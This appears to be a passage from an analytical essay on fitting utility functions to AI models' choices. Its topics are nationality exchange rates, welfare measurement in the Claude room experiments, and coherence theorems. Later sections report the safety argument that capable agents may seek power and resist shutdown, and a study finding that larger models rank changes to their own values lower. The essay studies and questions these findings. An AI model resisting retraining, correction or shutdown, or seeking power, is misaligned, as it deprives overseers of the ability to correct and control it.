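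Inferring from this curve that the model is willing to trade lives is a large step. The curve summarises many comparisons, so an analyst should check its prediction against direct choices, such as one Japanese life against two, five or nine American lives. The prompt's wording also matters, because it presented the options as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. News that people in a country have been saved may suggest something about how many were in danger, so preferring one piece of news to another isn't quite the same as deciding whom to save.

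Suppose a model always saves more lives, and favours Japan only when the numbers are equal. This procedure has no exchange rate between Japanese and American lives, because it never gives up a life for the sake of nationality. If the options save 1, 10 or 100 people, the model's ranking from worst to best begins with one American, one Japanese, ten Americans and ten Japanese. A fitted utility function that spaces these outcomes evenly puts one Japanese life halfway between one and ten American lives on a logarithmic scale, which gives an exchange rate of about 3.2. If the numbers double at each step instead, the rate is about 1.4. The fitted rate therefore depends on the spacing of the numbers the analyst chose.

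A tie-break alone probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's result, because the numbers would have to rise a hundredfold at each step to produce a rate of ten this way. But ties do seem to matter. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o rate choices between lives in different countries on two scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but consistently valued lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

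The four-point scale, like other forced choices, may have turned a tie into a preference, or the neutral answers may hide a real preference. Either way, the ranking depends on the available answers, and so does any exchange rate derived from it.

Reasoning also reduces the effect. The post *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* quotes Mazeika as saying that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. The post concludes that the whole effect disappears, which goes further than the quotation. A bias in answers given without reasoning would still matter if someone used a model that way to make decisions about people, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do after reasoning.

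*But Can't we Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?* argues that when economists recast a model of limited rationality as a standard one, the new version tends to bring "extra baggage" that the behaviour doesn't justify. For an AI system that uses nationality only to break ties, the exchange rate would be baggage of this kind.

### Utility and welfare

Even a utility function that perfectly fits an agent's preferences may not measure how well off the agent is. In an earlier example, a consistent dispatching agent was indifferent between job B and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of C. This made the step in utility from C to B three times the step from B to A.

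Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that utilities fitted to choices between lotteries needn't measure welfare, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Suppose the real benefits of C, B and A to the agent are 0, 50 and 100. The agent might still demand a 3/4 chance of A, with C otherwise, before giving up B, because it is cautious about risking its welfare. It would then make the same choices between these lotteries as an agent that is neutral about such risks and for whom the benefit of B is 75. To read welfare from the utilities, the analyst has to assume that the agent is neutral about such risks, which John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis.

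Utilities fitted to noisy choices are an even worse measure of welfare, because they are scaled relative to the noise. A wider spread of utilities may only reflect more consistent choices, so it doesn't show that a system has more to gain or lose.

### Letters in four rooms

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tried to measure welfare more directly by comparing what models say they like with what they do. They ask how to measure welfare if language models have it, without claiming that they do. They assume that satisfying preferences robustly correlates with welfare, but leave open whether it is itself good for the system or only tends to cause something good.

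The researchers first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three prompts 100 times each, and picked out the recurring topics. They then let each model explore four virtual rooms, each with 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, another had coding problems, the third had repetitive tasks, and the fourth had criticism of the model. A tour at the start showed the model what each room contained.

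Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In one, it could explore freely. In another, it had 200 coins, and entering the favourite room cost 20 coins while entering the room with criticism cost two. In the third, entering the favourite room earned two coins and entering the room with criticism earned 20. The table gives the average number of letters read in the favourite room, followed by the average number read in the room with criticism.

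| Model | Free exploration | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Opus 4 read most in its favourite room under all three conditions. Sonnet 4 did the same until rewards favoured criticism, and Sonnet 3.7 showed little preference until the rewards appeared. Tagliabue and Dung find the agreement between words and behaviour in the two newer models encouraging. They argue that if independent measures agree across many conditions, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing.

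However, the two measures aren't fully independent here, because the researchers wrote the letters in the favourite room to match topics the model already tended to write about. As with the "leisure" questions in *AI Revealed Preferences*, a model might simply pick whatever it most readily writes about, both when asked and when exploring.

The coins are also difficult to interpret as prices. The fee was for entering a room, so one payment of 20 coins out of 200 was enough to read all 20 letters. The models often failed to understand this, and nobody had told them what the coins were for. Tagliabue and Dung nevertheless compare the tenfold difference in fees with ordinary goods, for which demand usually falls as the price rises, and take the continued visits to the favourite room as a sign of strong preference.

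In the reward condition, the welfare conclusion depends on the description. If Sonnet 4 weighs coins against unpleasant letters on one scale, the coins more than make up for the criticism, and offering them leaves it better off. If it follows the rule "go where the displayed score rises fastest", the coins distract it from what it prefers, and it would be better off without them. An analyst could also treat "criticism with 20 coins" as a different option from "criticism", in which case Sonnet 4's choices don't conflict.

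The models' comments don't settle this. Opus 4 complained that the conversations it valued most earned the fewest coins, and in one session it stopped entering rooms to resist the temptation to collect more. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins per session, many of them after it had stopped reading letters, and described its behaviour as a success. These accounts could express different preferences or be the kind of text each model tends to write about such a situation.

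A second experiment used a questionnaire written for humans about autonomy, purpose and other parts of a good life. The questionnaire has 42 items, and total scores range from 42 to 294. The researchers gave each item to a fresh copy of the model and repeated the questionnaire about 20 times per condition. They then added instructions that shouldn't affect the answers.

| Added to the questionnaire | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
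|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 178 | 170 | 210 |
| Answer inside a code block | 204 | 191 | 213 |
| End sentences with a mathematical symbol | 194 | 172 | 194 |
| First rate an unrelated dialogue | 199 | 202 | 253 |
| Pretend to dislike cats | 195 | 198 | 236 |

Asking Opus 4 to put its answer in a code block raised its score by 26 points, over five times the typical variation between runs. But within each condition, the answers were mostly consistent with each other. As with the coffee mugs, each way of asking gives a stable answer, and we can't tell from the answers which one is right.

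Most other models couldn't take part because they refused to answer such questions up to 80–100% of the time. Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether either experiment measured welfare. They also accept that if preferences require consciousness or a particular internal structure, their results aren't strong evidence that the models have preferences. On that view, a welfare claim depends on what happens inside the model, which even perfect predictions of the room it enters wouldn't establish.

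### Must capable systems maximise utility?

According to a well-known argument about AI safety, capable systems will come to act as if they maximise expected utility, whatever their designers intend. An agent that violates the axioms can lose money for nothing, as the dispatching agent does to the broker. Capable agents, or their builders, will notice such losses and remove the cause. The resulting agent might seek power, because more resources help with almost any goal, and resist shutdown, because it can't pursue a goal after someone switches it off.

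Rohin Shah replied that any behaviour fits some utility function, so maximising one doesn't imply seeking power. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step in the argument. He argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing options that are worse by its own standards. For example, an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid such choices by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down.

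A version of this policy also protects the dispatching agent. Suppose it starts with A, which pays €30, and gives up €5 to swap it for C. The broker then offers B for another €5, which would leave the agent with a job worth €10. The agent refuses because it would rather have the original A, which it has already turned down. It keeps C, having paid only for a swap it wanted.

The policy doesn't make the agent's preferences consistent. The agent has passed up B, which it would ordinarily take over C, and it would still choose in a cycle if someone offered it each pair as a new choice. But the broker can no longer lead it back to A with less money. Adam Bales also concluded in 2023 that the argument from exploitation fails, although he thinks the way it fails helps in working out how to model advanced systems.

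These replies show that a capable system need not maximise expected utility, though it still might. AI Impacts defends the weaker claim that losses from inconsistency push agents towards coherence, and a builder might well find it easier to remove a preference cycle than to add a memory of past offers. The strength of this push depends on how often a system meets situations where inconsistency leads to losses, which the theorems don't specify.

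Some evidence supports the predicted trend. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare lotteries with guaranteed outcomes, and found that in larger models the utility of a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. This held even when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with a future election. They also had models rank futures in which one of the model's own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to rank a reversal lower when the current preference was stronger. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models become more opposed to changes in their own values as they get larger, but say it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

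A model could produce the reversal result by following a procedure, without wanting to keep its values. Suppose a model strongly prefers a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike. The reversed future contains an AI system that prefers the asteroid strike. A model that always picked the less alarming statement would reject that future, and would reject it most firmly where the original preference was strongest. The utility description gives us reason to worry that the model might interfere with retraining, but under the procedural description its answers are little evidence of that. Researchers would have to give it an opportunity to interfere to find out.

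### Changing a weight or changing a rule

The description also affects how to correct a system. Mazeika and colleagues recommend reshaping a model's utilities directly, because they think training that changes only outward behaviour may leave undesirable values in place. This recommendation assumes that the utilities help produce the behaviour.

Suppose the operator wants the dispatching agent to take C over B. The operator has to lower the program's two-hour threshold, which also makes the agent take B over A. If the program instead used the formula pay + w × hours overdue, raising w above 5 would be enough. A developer who trains a language model on examples can't see which of these changes the training has made, so the developer should test pairs with other gaps in lateness as well as the pair used in training.

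An auditor who fits a weighted sum to the rule-following agent may waste effort on a safeguard that it doesn't need. The opposite mistake can be dangerous. Suppose another agent does use the weighted sum, with w = 200. It takes the later job in every test with pay differences up to €400, so an auditor might conclude that it follows a strict rule. But the agent would switch to the other job if that job paid €601 more.

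### Keeping the conclusions that survive

An analyst can deal with this by stating each conclusion under every description that passed the earlier checks. For the dispatching agent, these descriptions include the two-hour rule and a utility function equal to pay, minus €100 if the agent leaves a job waiting that is more than two hours later. Both reproduce the agent's choices between pairs of jobs and among all three.

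| Conclusion | Two-hour rule | Utility with the €100 penalty | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes C over A | Yes | Yes | Keep it |
| Adding C to A and B changes its choice from A to B | Yes | Yes | Keep it |
| It values each hour of delay at a fixed sum | No | No | Reject it |
| It takes C over A even if A pays €500 | Yes | No | Test it |
| B is the best job for it | Only with a further assumption about welfare | Only if utility measures welfare | Leave it open |

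The list of descriptions needs limits. Without them, it would include a description in which the system wants the opposite of everything it does, since that also fits the behavior, and almost no conclusion about goals would hold across the whole list. Bernheim's treatment of Norman suggests a reasonable limit, which is that anyone who proposes a hidden goal should name a setting in which it would affect behavior. The analyst should set this requirement before seeing which conclusions hold under it.

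The same method applies to changes in how the questions are asked. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), eight models answered 18 dilemmas in two languages. Switching to English reversed two to six of each model's answers but did not change how the models' profiles related to each other. A comparison between models could therefore hold in both languages, but a claim about what a model values in absolute terms would need to name the language. Similarly, the claim that GPT-4o favours some nationalities when it has to choose still holds given the results on neutral answers, but the claim that it would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life does not.

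Sometimes an operator has to act before the tests are complete. If any description that the tests haven't yet ruled out implies that an urgent job could be left waiting, the operator should plan for that possibility.
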